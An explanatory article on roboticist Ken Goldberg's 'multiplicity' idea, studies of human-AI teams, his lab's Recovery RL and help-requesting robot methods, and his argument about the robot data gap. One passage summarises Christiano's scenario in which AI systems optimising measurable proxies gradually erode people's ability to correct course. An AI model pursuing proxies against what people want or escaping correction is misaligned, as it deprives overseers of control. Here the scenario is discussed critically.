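# Ken Goldberg on multiplicity, the robot data gap and AI hype

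## Multiplicity: Goldberg's alternative to the singularity, 2015 to 2019

Ken Goldberg (born 1961) is an American roboticist and artist. He is a professor of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and leads its AUTOLAB, where students and postdocs work mostly on getting robots to handle objects. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses, and Jacobi Robotics. He was chief scientist of both when 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, interviewed him for its podcast. As an artist he made the Telegarden (1995), a real garden with a robot arm that anyone on the web could steer to plant and water seeds. By September 2026, when he gave the interview in AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026), he had published more than 450 papers and the US National Academy of Engineering had just elected him.

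Goldberg uses "multiplicity" to mean diverse groups of people and diverse groups of machines solving problems together. He proposed it in January 2015 as a reply to the "singularity", a hypothetical point when machines surpass human intelligence and people lose control of events, or keep it only in some unrecognisable form. The writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had popularised the word, and by 2014 famous scientists were issuing similar warnings. *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted part of a book review in which Goldberg quoted a warning by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears. In the review, Goldberg compared these fears to the "yellow peril", the racist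 panic over Chinese workers in nineteenth-century America.

A robot's policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that turns what it senses into what it does next. Manipulation means handling objects, which includes grasping, moving, inserting and folding them. It is hard partly because so many things can vary. An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers brings the total to about twenty. Small errors also matter, since a contact point one millimetre off can mean a dropped glass. Model-based methods control the robot through explicit geometry and physics, which engineers can inspect and test part by part. A solution that works in one corner of the workspace also works in another because the same mathematics applies. Model-free methods learn the policy from data, usually with a neural network, and have no explicit model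 of the physics.

### From Davos to the classroom

Goldberg first presented the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in an Oxford-style debate on whether machines will make better decisions than humans. In his written version for the Forum, *Will machines make better decisions than humans?*, he rejected the framing of "us versus the machines" and wrote that the best decisions will come from diverse groups of humans working with diverse groups of machines. A month later, in Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity* (2015), he wrote more bluntly that most roboticists think the singularity is nonsense.

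Goldberg's first premise is that multiplicity already exists. His main example in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, his longer 2015 essay, is web search. Google's engine needs many different algorithms, but it also needs people to write pages, link to them, and provide feedback by clicking on some results and skipping others. *Multiplicity: How AI and Robots Can Diversify, Rather than Replace, Human Thinking*, his fullest statement of the case, adds spam filters, which improve each time someone marks a message as junk or moves one out of the junk folder. It also adds the recommenders at Amazon and Netflix, which cluster people and items on the assumption that similar people have similar tastes. Because new items arrive and tastes change, the systems "would quickly become outdated and deteriorate" if people stopped providing input.

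The next two premises concern diversity among machines and among people. In a 2017 Wall Street Journal op-ed, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?*, Goldberg cited a theorem about ensembles, which are sets of algorithms whose outputs are combined into a single answer. He wrote that a sufficiently diverse ensemble will always outperform a single member. He also cited experiments on human group problem-solving in which, by his reading, a group's diversity mattered more than its total IQ.

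Goldberg concluded that researchers should stop asking when machines will surpass us and ask how people can work with them in new ways. He also argued that schools should teach what AI and robots cannot replicate, which he listed as creativity, curiosity, imagination, empathy, communication, diversity and innovation. He cited the American High School Movement as a precedent. By his figures, 10% of American students attended high school in 1910, when machines were starting to replace farm workers, and 80% did by 1950. He wanted a "Multiplicity Movement" on that scale, with adaptive software that would identify and develop each student's strengths. In January 2019 he wrote about people and robots working together in "Robots and the Return to Collaborative Intelligence", a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

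The first premise is true of search and spam, but it supports his argument less than he suggests. A person who skips a link supplies data, but she doesn't take part in the decision as a colleague would, and she has no say in how the company uses that data. Some capable systems also don't need a stream of human data. AmbiStack, a robot from Goldberg's own company that packs boxes onto pallets, learned by trying strategies repeatedly in a simulator, without copying human packers. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview for the automation trade, he said that it leaves 30% less empty space than a competing commercial system and that he thinks it packs better than people do.

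### Does a diverse group always win?

The theorem matters more because Goldberg relies on it so heavily. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management (2020), he called it "formal proof" that diverse teams do better than homogeneous ones, a pattern he said also appears among people. The theorem concerns random forests, a technique he credits to Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of simple questions. A random forest builds many such trees, each using a random sample of the data and a random choice of variables, and combines their votes.

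What Breiman proved in his 2001 paper on random forests is an upper limit on the forest's error:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar{\rho}\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the trees, meaning the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the most popular wrong one, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between trees. The limit falls as the trees get stronger and less alike, so diversity does help. But the formula doesn't compare the forest with any single tree. Suppose there are two possible answers, the average tree is right 80% of the time, which makes $s = 0.6$, and the correlation is 0.2. The limit is then about 36% error, while the average tree is wrong only 20% of the time. Breiman expected the limit to be loose, and real forests usually have much lower error.

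He did prove a direct comparison for forests that predict a number instead of a category. If the trees are unbiased, the forest's error is at most $\bar{\rho}$ times the average error of its trees. This is a good result and close to what Goldberg wanted, but it compares the forest with its average tree, not its best one. Saying that a random forest usually beats a single tree is sound practical advice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it always does. Requiring the trees to be "sufficiently diverse" doesn't fix this unless the phrase simply means diverse enough to beat the single tree.

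When members differ in skill, a group can outperform its average member and still do worse than its best one. If three voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are ($0.7^3 = 0.343$) or when exactly two are ($3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$). That adds up to 78.4%, about eight points better than any of them alone. If an expert who is right 95% of the time replaces one of them, the majority is right when both weaker voters are right (0.49) or when they split and the expert breaks the tie correctly ($0.42 \times 0.95 = 0.399$). The total is 88.9%, about six points worse than letting the expert decide alone. Voting with two 70% colleagues beats the expert's own judgment only if the expert is right less than about 84.5% of the time.

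The group can avoid the loss if it knows whom to trust. If it weighted each opinion by the voter's track record, it would follow the 95% expert every time and score 95%, but the other two would contribute nothing. All of this assumes that the voters' errors are independent, since three voters who always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one.

So diversity helps when members have similar skill and different blind spots, or when each is better at some recognisable part of the job. It is less clear that the theorem applies to people. For the claim about IQ, Goldberg cited a 2010 paper by Anita Woolley and colleagues. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes its finding as a collective intelligence factor in groups, distinct from individual IQ. That is a different claim from "diversity matters more than IQ". People also influence each other, unlike the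 trees in a random forest. The same 2026 paper cites work by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which social influence reduced a group's diversity and could make it less accurate. Goldberg acknowledged to Deutsche Telekom that there is "not a good science" behind why groups do better, and neither a theory nor enough data.

### What happened when researchers tested the teams

There is now plenty of data on people working with AI, and it fits the arithmetic of the three voters rather well. The first large synthesis was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. For each comparison, they checked whether the team beat the person alone, which they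 call augmentation, and whether it beat the better of the person and the AI working alone, which they call synergy.

Augmentation was clear, at $g = 0.64$, where Hedges' $g$ is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Synergy was negative, at −0.23. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would have done better to use the stronger party alone.

The average combines two opposite results, though. Adding the AI produced a gain over both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but adding people lowered the result when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both outcomes with the same task interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In sorting photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro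 and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Teams' performance also varied by task. They did worse when choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and better when creating something open-ended (0.19), though there were so few creation cases that the gain could be due to chance.

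Goldberg could fairly object that little of this is multiplicity. In more than 95% of the systems, a human received an algorithm's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the human and the algorithm the parts each was better at. They showed a small gain, again too uncertain to rely on. The analysis also leaves out any task that neither a human nor an algorithm can do alone.

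But newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 study, had gathered 1,955 comparisons of human-AI teams with people alone, and the teams were ahead by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the teams fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, though the margins of error overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result for decision tasks where the AI is already stronger: the human contribution has repeatedly been negative unless the collaboration was carefully designed. In radiology, for example, AI predictions failed to improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

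The best evidence for Goldberg comes from studies with designs closer to his. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that took more than 2,100 written case descriptions and over 40,000 diagnoses, from medical professionals and five AI models, and simulated groups of every composition. Groups of several people and several models were the most accurate. Pooled AI models alone outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the answer when the models failed, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. This supports the ensemble argument under favorable conditions, since a formula combined the answers and no doctor had to decide whether to trust a machine. The study also used text rather than patients, and its language models were from the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3. Stronger models could still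 make different mistakes from doctors, but they would make fewer of them, and the voting arithmetic suggests that the human share of the gain would then shrink.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives an example that involves people. A classical stock-control algorithm passed its recommendation to a language model, which passed its own recommendation to a person, who made the decision. All three together scored about 10% better than the better of two pairs, the algorithm with a person and the algorithm with the language model. This is close to what Goldberg described in 2015, since three different kinds of participants each contributed something.

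### Creativity, and how far off the singularity is

Multiplicity depends on people being good at something machines are bad at, and Goldberg proposed creativity in Nautilus' *Robots Can't Dance* (2015). He argued that generating ideas is easy but recognising the good ones is hard. A laptop could pair each of 10,000 film titles with every other, giving 100 million pitches. Some would be excellent, but no program could identify those. A classifier trained on past hits would look for existing patterns and miss anything from "out of left field". Five years later, in the interview with the Rotman School of Management, he said he had yet to see any evidence that AI could do anything truly creative.

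He has since changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that language models are "astoundingly good" at things that surprise him, including creativity, though he still described this as interpolation, a recombining of things they had seen. In November 2025, he told A3 that he had been wrong, at least about images. With text, he was struck by a model's response to a standard creativity test. He asked it for uses of a guitar pick, and it produced a hundred at once, including a miniature sail for a toy boat. "I cannot deny that," he said, though he was still waiting for a great joke from a model.

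A project from Goldberg's own lab bears more directly on his 2015 argument than the guitar pick does. Given a word such as "giraffe" and a picture of some blocks, an off-the-shelf vision-language model proposes ten ways to build it, compares them and picks the best one. A simulator then checks that the structure will stand, and a robot builds it. Goldberg had thought that machines could not, in principle, pick the best option. This system can, although it fails on some words and a block giraffe is far simpler than a good film.

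Goldberg's forecasts about machines in general have a mixed record. In the 2020 interview he called the idea of superintelligence dominating humans "science fiction" and expected people to stay far ahead in general intelligence and dexterity for at least 20 years, and maybe 50 to 100. He also did not expect to see a self-driving taxi "in our lifetime", but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that October. His forecast about dexterity has held up much better, since robots still struggle with household objects that a child can handle. It is too early to judge his forecast about general intelligence, but his view has changed. By late 2025 he was saying that language models have to some extent passed the Turing test and come up with original ideas. Since both driverless taxis and machine creativity surprised him, he has little basis for confidence about 2040.

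The serious version of the opposing view does not depend on dates. Hawking, Russell and their co-authors made a conditional claim about what happens if people build machines more capable than themselves. The fact that today's search engine needs our clicks does not refute that claim. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described one route in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In his scenario, people train ever more capable systems on what they can measure, such as reported crime, instead of what they want, which is less crime. The measure and the goal diverge, and society gradually loses the ability to correct course, even though people never stop providing input. Click-driven recommenders, which Goldberg offers as an example of multiplicity, are an early and mild case of training on a measurable stand-in. In his essays, Goldberg conflates supplying a system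 with data and having authority over it.

Multiplicity is useful in practice if people and machines make different mistakes, because a mixed group of overseers should then catch more of them than either kind alone. That would make it worth building systems that let people intervene, as Goldberg's lab later did with robots that call on human supervisors. But the idea gives no reason to keep those people once they make the system perform worse, and Goldberg has said little about this in public. The host of 80,000 Hours noted that Goldberg puts little weight on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but they did not debate it.

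### Jobs

Goldberg's view of work has hardly changed in a decade. "I don't think robots will steal jobs – they'll shift jobs," he told AIhub in September 2026. He expects people to spend more time with other people, and there are already too few teachers, nurses and carers. He had made the economic case in May, in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* American unemployment is still around 4% after a century of cars, computers and mobile phones. There were six workers for every retired person thirty years ago, and there are three now. He argues that a country in that position is short of workers, not jobs.

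The demographic point is strong, and so is the one about manual trades, given how slowly robot dexterity has improved. But his case is mostly about robots, and the trouble so far is in office work, where robots' limited dexterity doesn't protect workers. The same article cites a November 2025 study that found a 16% decline in certain entry-level positions since ChatGPT's release. Goldberg partly agrees, saying that AI has made it harder for computer science graduates to find jobs than it was five years ago, but he expects them to adapt. The national unemployment rate can stay near 4% while entry-level jobs in a particular career disappear, so a steady rate can't settle the matter. In 2020, before he had talked to a language model about guitar picks, he called the replacement of journalists, doctors and lawyers "not even remotely possible" because, he said, the nuances of communication in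 those jobs were far beyond AI.

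## Recovery RL and robots that ask for help, 2020 to 2022

Goldberg's essays don't explain how a machine would know that it needs a person. His lab came to that question through robot safety. In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot tries actions, receives a reward when the task goes well, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. To learn, it has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and on a physical robot some of those actions break things. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

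Brijen Thananjeyan and Ashwin Balakrishna, both at Berkeley, jointly led the work, with Goldberg as senior author and other co-authors from Stanford and Google. They use "constraint violation" for an event the robot must avoid, such as a collision or a toppled object. Most earlier methods trained a single policy both to earn reward and to avoid violations. Those aims conflict while the robot is still exploring, so Recovery RL assigns each to a separate policy.

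### How the algorithm works

The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy does the opposite. A safety critic, which is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in a violation, determines which of the two controls the robot at each step. The critic came from earlier work by Krishnan Srinivasan, a co-author here, and colleagues. It learns to satisfy this equation:

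$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. If there is a violation, the score is 1 and the calculation stops, because a violation ends the attempt. Otherwise the score is the expected score at the next step, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. A recorded violation therefore gives a high score to the step just before it, a slightly lower one to the step before that, and so on.

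At every step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's score is at or below a threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the robot carries it out. If the score is higher, the recovery policy chooses an action instead. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} = 0.3$. An action that leads to a certain collision three steps ahead scores $0.9^3 = 0.73$, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is twelve steps ahead, the score is $0.9^{12} = 0.28$ and the task policy keeps control, but one step later the score reaches 0.31 and recovery begins. The score also reflects probability, so a 40% chance of a collision on the very next step (0.36) triggers recovery and a 30% chance (0.27) does not. The experiments used more short-sighted settings, which by the same arithmetic start recovery between two and eight steps before a certain collision.

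The critic scores the robot's actual behavior, including when the recovery policy takes over, so moving close to an obstacle is not considered risky if that policy can reliably back the robot away.

The team built the recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version is a network that learns to output whichever action the critic scores lowest. The model-based version learns to predict how the scene will change, simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest total risk. (This model comes from data, not from an engineer's geometry and physics.)

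The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, because the critic needs examples of crashes to learn to predict them. The recordings don't need to show the task going well. For the navigation tasks, the team placed the robot at random points and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For the manipulation tasks, they steered the gripper towards the target and added random jitter once it was close enough to knock something over.

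The last component of Recovery RL relabels actions in the task policy's training data. Suppose the task policy proposes moving forward into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. Recovery RL stores the proposed action, moving forward, together with what happened next. The task policy then learns as if driving at a wall sent the robot backwards, so it learns that this is a poor way to reach the goal. If the stored action were backing away, the task policy would learn nothing about moving forward, so it would keep proposing that and the recovery policy would keep overruling it. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the robot actually took.

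### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

The simulations covered six tasks. In four of them the robot had to get past obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, and one of these added a moving arm to avoid. Each method was trained ten times, with different random choices each time. The comparison methods were five earlier safe-learning methods and one that ignored safety. All those that used a safety critic got one with the same pretraining, so the experiments mostly compared ways of using the critic.

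Thananjeyan and colleagues divided each method's successes by its violations over all of training, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher on this ratio than the next best method. The ratio exaggerates differences between methods with few violations. For example, a method with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation halves that. The separate counts are more reassuring, because they show that Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, on every task except block extraction with the moving arm, and that it was among the safest throughout.

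On block extraction, though, only the model-based version clearly won. The team attributes the model-free version's much weaker result to errors in the critic that planning can partly make up for.

The physical test used a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate, expensive and rather imprecise cable-driven arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three seeds, Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but it was compared with only two others, one of which did not account for safety. A second test, with an invisible keep-out zone, gave a similar result. The two tests together are still limited evidence for a method whose main purpose is to protect physical robots.

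The team also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on block extraction. Performance fell sharply without pretraining, and much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. The method also worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The full set contained 363 steps with a toppled block, so a proportional sample of 1,000 would contain about 18. Someone still has to produce these examples, which does little harm when the worst outcome is a toppled block but is much harder to justify when a violation means a broken arm or an injured person.

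Recovery RL has no formal guarantee either, because its critic and recovery policy learn from limited data and can be wrong. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter with proven safety properties kept violations at zero in two tasks, across five seeds, without lowering final performance. But someone has to build such a filter first, which is hard when the robot must learn from images what counts as dangerous.

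When Recovery RL failed in simulation, the recovery policy was usually already in control. This was true of 83% to 86% of violations in the maze and at least 95% in basic block extraction. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this encouraging, because the robot could call a human supervisor at that point instead.

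That suggestion has two problems. First, their count attributes violations to the recovery policy even when the critic detected the danger too late, and a person would then be called too late as well. Second, none of the violations on the surgical robot happened under the recovery policy. The weak part there was the critic, which has to detect danger before the robot can call a person.

### When to call a person

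A year later the lab had a method built around that call. It was for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Such robots tend to fail when they drift into situations that nobody demonstrated. One remedy is teleoperation, in which a person briefly steers the robot remotely and the corrections become new training data. But if the person decides when to step in, she has to watch constantly, which is impractical with several robots.

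In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues had the robot ask for help when its situation was novel or risky. To measure novelty, they trained several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and checked how much the policies' proposed actions differed. They defined risk as one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal. A network learned to estimate that chance through nearly the same recursion as the safety critic, with success in place of a crash. The robot needs both tests because some familiar steps, such as threading a ring over a peg, are still easy to get wrong.

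The supervisor sets a budget for requests for help, for example 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets the thresholds for novelty and risk so that only the top 1% of situations seen so far exceed each one. Since the budget applies to each test separately, the total can exceed 1%. In the ring task, the robot asked for help on 1.15% of steps because of novelty and 0.79% because of risk. The robot takes control back when its proposals closely match what the person is doing and the estimated risk is below its usual level.

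In simulation, the trained robot threaded the ring on its own 73 times out of 100. It succeeded 57 times when a person had chosen when to intervene during training, and 24 times when it had only copied demonstrations. Removing either test lowered the score to 49. With help available, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials.

The main result comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method (9.2 against 5.1), and the people found 58% more pairs of cards (33 against 21). On a physical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials without help. The version in which a person chose when to intervene succeeded in 10, a difference too small to show which was better.

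A person steering throughout could presumably thread every ring, so this isn't the gain that researchers studying human-AI teams were looking for. ThriftyDAgger instead saves the person's attention, at least once training is over. During training, it required about 44 human actions per attempt, roughly twice as many as when the person decided when to take over.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved on to many robots with several supervisors, an arrangement that companies such as Waymo already used in some form. There are too few supervisors to help every robot at once, so the algorithm ranks the robots. Those that have already failed and need a reset come first, then the most uncertain ones, then those at greatest risk according to a safety critic like Recovery RL's. Early in training, however, it leaves failed robots idle because supervisors are more useful showing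 the others what to do.

They measured "return on human effort", the fleet's total reward divided by the human time it used, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, the algorithm's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. In the two walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave a better return than 25 or 50. A single supervisor spent all the time on resets and still fell behind.

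The supervisors in these simulations were themselves trained programs. In a physical test with four robot arms and two real people, the new algorithm's advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues say this is likely because a safety critic is harder to train on images, and because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robot look uncertain when it doesn't need help. In a follow-up test of what the simulated robots had learned, those whose supervisors had been assigned at random did better on the hardest task, turning a cube in a robot hand. They completed 7,360 turns, against 6,033 for robots trained with the new algorithm.

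Fleet-DAgger is probably the closest the lab came in these years to building multiplicity, in which groups of people and machines work together. But by its measure, the best fleet gets the most done with the least human help.

### Recovery RL as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the two-policy design, but they have been replacing the safety critic. *Recova* (2026), a system that helps robots recover from failed manipulation, cites Recovery RL as a precedent for a separate recovery controller. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues start from the same idea, but their robot simulates the next few steps with a learned model instead of relying on a single risk score. When they put Recovery RL's critic back in, failures rose in all four simulated tasks. The increase was 92% in a task with a rolling ball, but the smallest increase, 14%, was within the noise. On a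 real arm, their full method cut failures by 73% compared with training without a recovery policy.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports the harshest results for Recovery RL, from tests on simulated walking robots. A four-legged robot called Go1 fell 1,753 times in training with the paper's version of Recovery RL and 17,458 times with a standard algorithm that had no recovery policy, though Recovery RL earned much less reward. Another robot, Ant, fell more often with Recovery RL than with the standard algorithm, 51,987 times against 37,600. Ant's recovery controller often failed, and the robot kept returning to states from which it couldn't be rescued.

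Daneshmand and colleagues tested a modified version of Recovery RL. They replaced the learned critic with a hand-designed limit on the robot's posture, which they loosened as training went on. They also moved the relabelling rule into an algorithm that learns only from what its current policy has just done. There, relabelling attributes another controller's results to the policy, which biases every update. They accept that the rule makes sense in Recovery RL, whose learning algorithm can use recorded steps from any source. The Ant result applies more broadly, because relabelling can't make up for a recovery policy that doesn't work.

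*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses the problem seen on the surgical robot, where the critic missed danger. Its critic also estimates how much evidence supports its score, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. ThriftyDAgger had used much the same pair of tests to decide when to call a person. Across three tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with a baseline that had an ordinary critic and the same recovery policy, though it again had no formal guarantee. The largest reduction came on a real arm learning to plug in a USB connector, where training runs averaged 15 unsafe events with SEVI, 35 with the ordinary critic and 37 with a method that only penalised violations.

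## The robot data gap and the case against humanoid hype, 2024 to 2026

Goldberg's lab built Recovery RL and ThriftyDAgger for robots that learn one task at a time from a modest amount of data. By 2024 most of the excitement in robotics was about learning on a far larger scale. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs the robot's motions. Supporters expect one such model, given enough data, to handle nearly any physical task, much as ChatGPT handles nearly any subject.

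Goldberg began giving talks on how much data that would take in April 2024. In August 2025 he published the argument as an editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human expertise. Goldberg accepts that general methods such as learning will eventually win in robotics too, but he questions when.

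### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg measures the data behind language models by how long a person would need to read it. He credits the idea to a 2024 post by Kevin Black, a researcher at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) he gave the reading speed as 238 words a minute. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.75 words each in English. For 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used to train its Llama 3 model in 2024, the calculation is:

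$$\frac{15\times 10^{12}\times 0.75}{238\times 60\times 24\times 365}\approx 90{,}000\ \text{years}$$

100,000 years is therefore a fair round estimate of the reading time, assuming the reader never stops. The largest set of teleoperated robot data Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. This fits the roughly 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence had collected for π0, its first vision-language-action model. Many people and robots had needed just under a year to record that much, so at current rates, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. He later told The Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point".

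The comparison assumes, without good reason, that a minute of reading and a minute of robot work yield equal amounts of data. A person reads about 320 tokens a minute. In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton assumes that a robot filming at ten frames a second collects one useful token per frame, or 600 a minute. He chose this low number because robot data is repetitive. Each image contains hundreds of tokens, and if they all counted, the gap would shrink to a few hundred years.

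Goldberg thinks the error is in the other direction, because motion is harder to learn than text. He told 80,000 Hours that language is one-dimensional, a string of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000. Motion has a dimension for every degree of freedom, about 20 for a hand and more than 50 for a humanoid with two dexterous hands and arms. He compares learning to throwing darts, with a learner doing well near the points it has already hit. At ten samples per dimension, a flat dartboard would take 100 darts to cover, and a 20-dimensional one would take $10^{20}$.

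This shows that the space of motions is enormous, but not how many examples a robot needs. There are about $10^{86}$ ways to arrange 20 words from a vocabulary of 20,000, yet language models learned to write from roughly $10^{13}$ words because real sentences follow patterns. Useful hand motions do too. Goldberg's own view of hardware also weakens the argument, because a robot with a simple gripper doesn't have 20 finger joints to control. He expects such grippers to achieve more than humanlike hands, since surgeons can take out an appendix with simple pincers.

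### Teleoperation, simulation and video

The editorial considers four sources of robot data, which has to pair video with the commands that moved the robot. Teleoperation records both, but slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, which yields only eight hours of repetitive data. Goldberg sees the same lack of variety in Open X-Embodiment, a shared robot dataset whose paper he co-wrote with some 150 others. It covers 160,000 tasks, but most of them amount to picking up one object and putting it on another, he said in his plenary at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), which Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授* (2026) published in Chinese.

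Simulation is much faster. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, the humanoid company Figure simulated years of walking practice in a few hours, and its real robot could then walk. Goldberg agrees that simulation works for walking, flying and backflips. He objects to using it for manipulation, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness, and nobody can measure or model these accurately. He makes an exception for simply lifting things, which depends mostly on geometry.

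In the editorial, Goldberg is most pessimistic about video. YouTube has about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but flat images don't show exactly how fingers moved in three dimensions. He wrote that nobody expects a solution in the foreseeable future.

This objection has held up least well, because researchers now record motion along with new videos instead of recovering it from old ones. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) describes a VLA trained on 20,854 hours of first-person video labelled with wrist and hand movements, then adapted to a robot's body using a small set of matched human and robot recordings. The paper reports that the transfer of fine hand skills from people to robots depends on the amount of human data. Physical Intelligence had reported in December 2025 that such transfer emerges as its models grow.

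The robotics company Generalist has gone furthest in replacing robot data with human data. It first trained its GEN-1 model, announced in April 2026, on more than 500,000 hours of data from people wearing low-cost recording devices, with no robot data. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each new task. Those 500,000 hours do nothing to close the gap as Goldberg defines it. But if they can replace most of the robot data, his definition leaves out the data that matters most.

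### Good old-fashioned engineering and the data flywheel

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already at work. Factories run thousands of them around the clock, but most repeat the same weld and hardly anyone saves the data. General-purpose robots would collect far more useful data, but they don't exist yet. He proposes starting with a narrow job, such as sorting packages, and getting a robot good enough at it that customers will pay. The robot records data as it works, and that data improves it and helps it learn related skills, which brings in more work and more data. He calls this loop a data flywheel.

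To get the first robots to that standard, he relies on good old-fashioned engineering (GOFE), by which he means model-based methods organised into separate modules. One module might use inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place. Another might use a Kalman filter, which merges noisy sensor readings into a running estimate. Engineers can replace one module without changing the others, and some modules can be learned networks.

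Ambi Robotics is his main example. Its sorting machines grew out of Dex-Net, a system his lab trained on 6 million synthetic grasps of 10,000 object models. In the lab it could pick up nearly anything, including visitors' car keys. But the team hadn't tested it much on bags, which are very common in shipping. If a suction cup lands on a fold, the fold opens as the bag rises, the seal breaks and the bag drops. Ambi's machines collected data in customers' warehouses and learned from it how to handle bags.

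By 2025 Ambi had collected 22 years of robot data in four years and sorted more than 100 million packages. An abstract for one of Goldberg's talks, published by MIT LIDS, puts the data at 200,000 hours, which works out to about 500 packages per machine-hour. The data is plentiful and reliable, but nearly all of it comes from the same job. Goldberg cites Ambi's second product, the box-stacking AmbiStack, as evidence that the flywheel leads to new skills, though training in a simulator also contributed to AmbiStack's abilities.

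Goldberg has a commercial interest here because he co-founded Ambi and recommends the approach it sells. He signed the editorial with both his Berkeley and Ambi affiliations. He has also said that a backlash against humanoids would hurt companies like Ambi.

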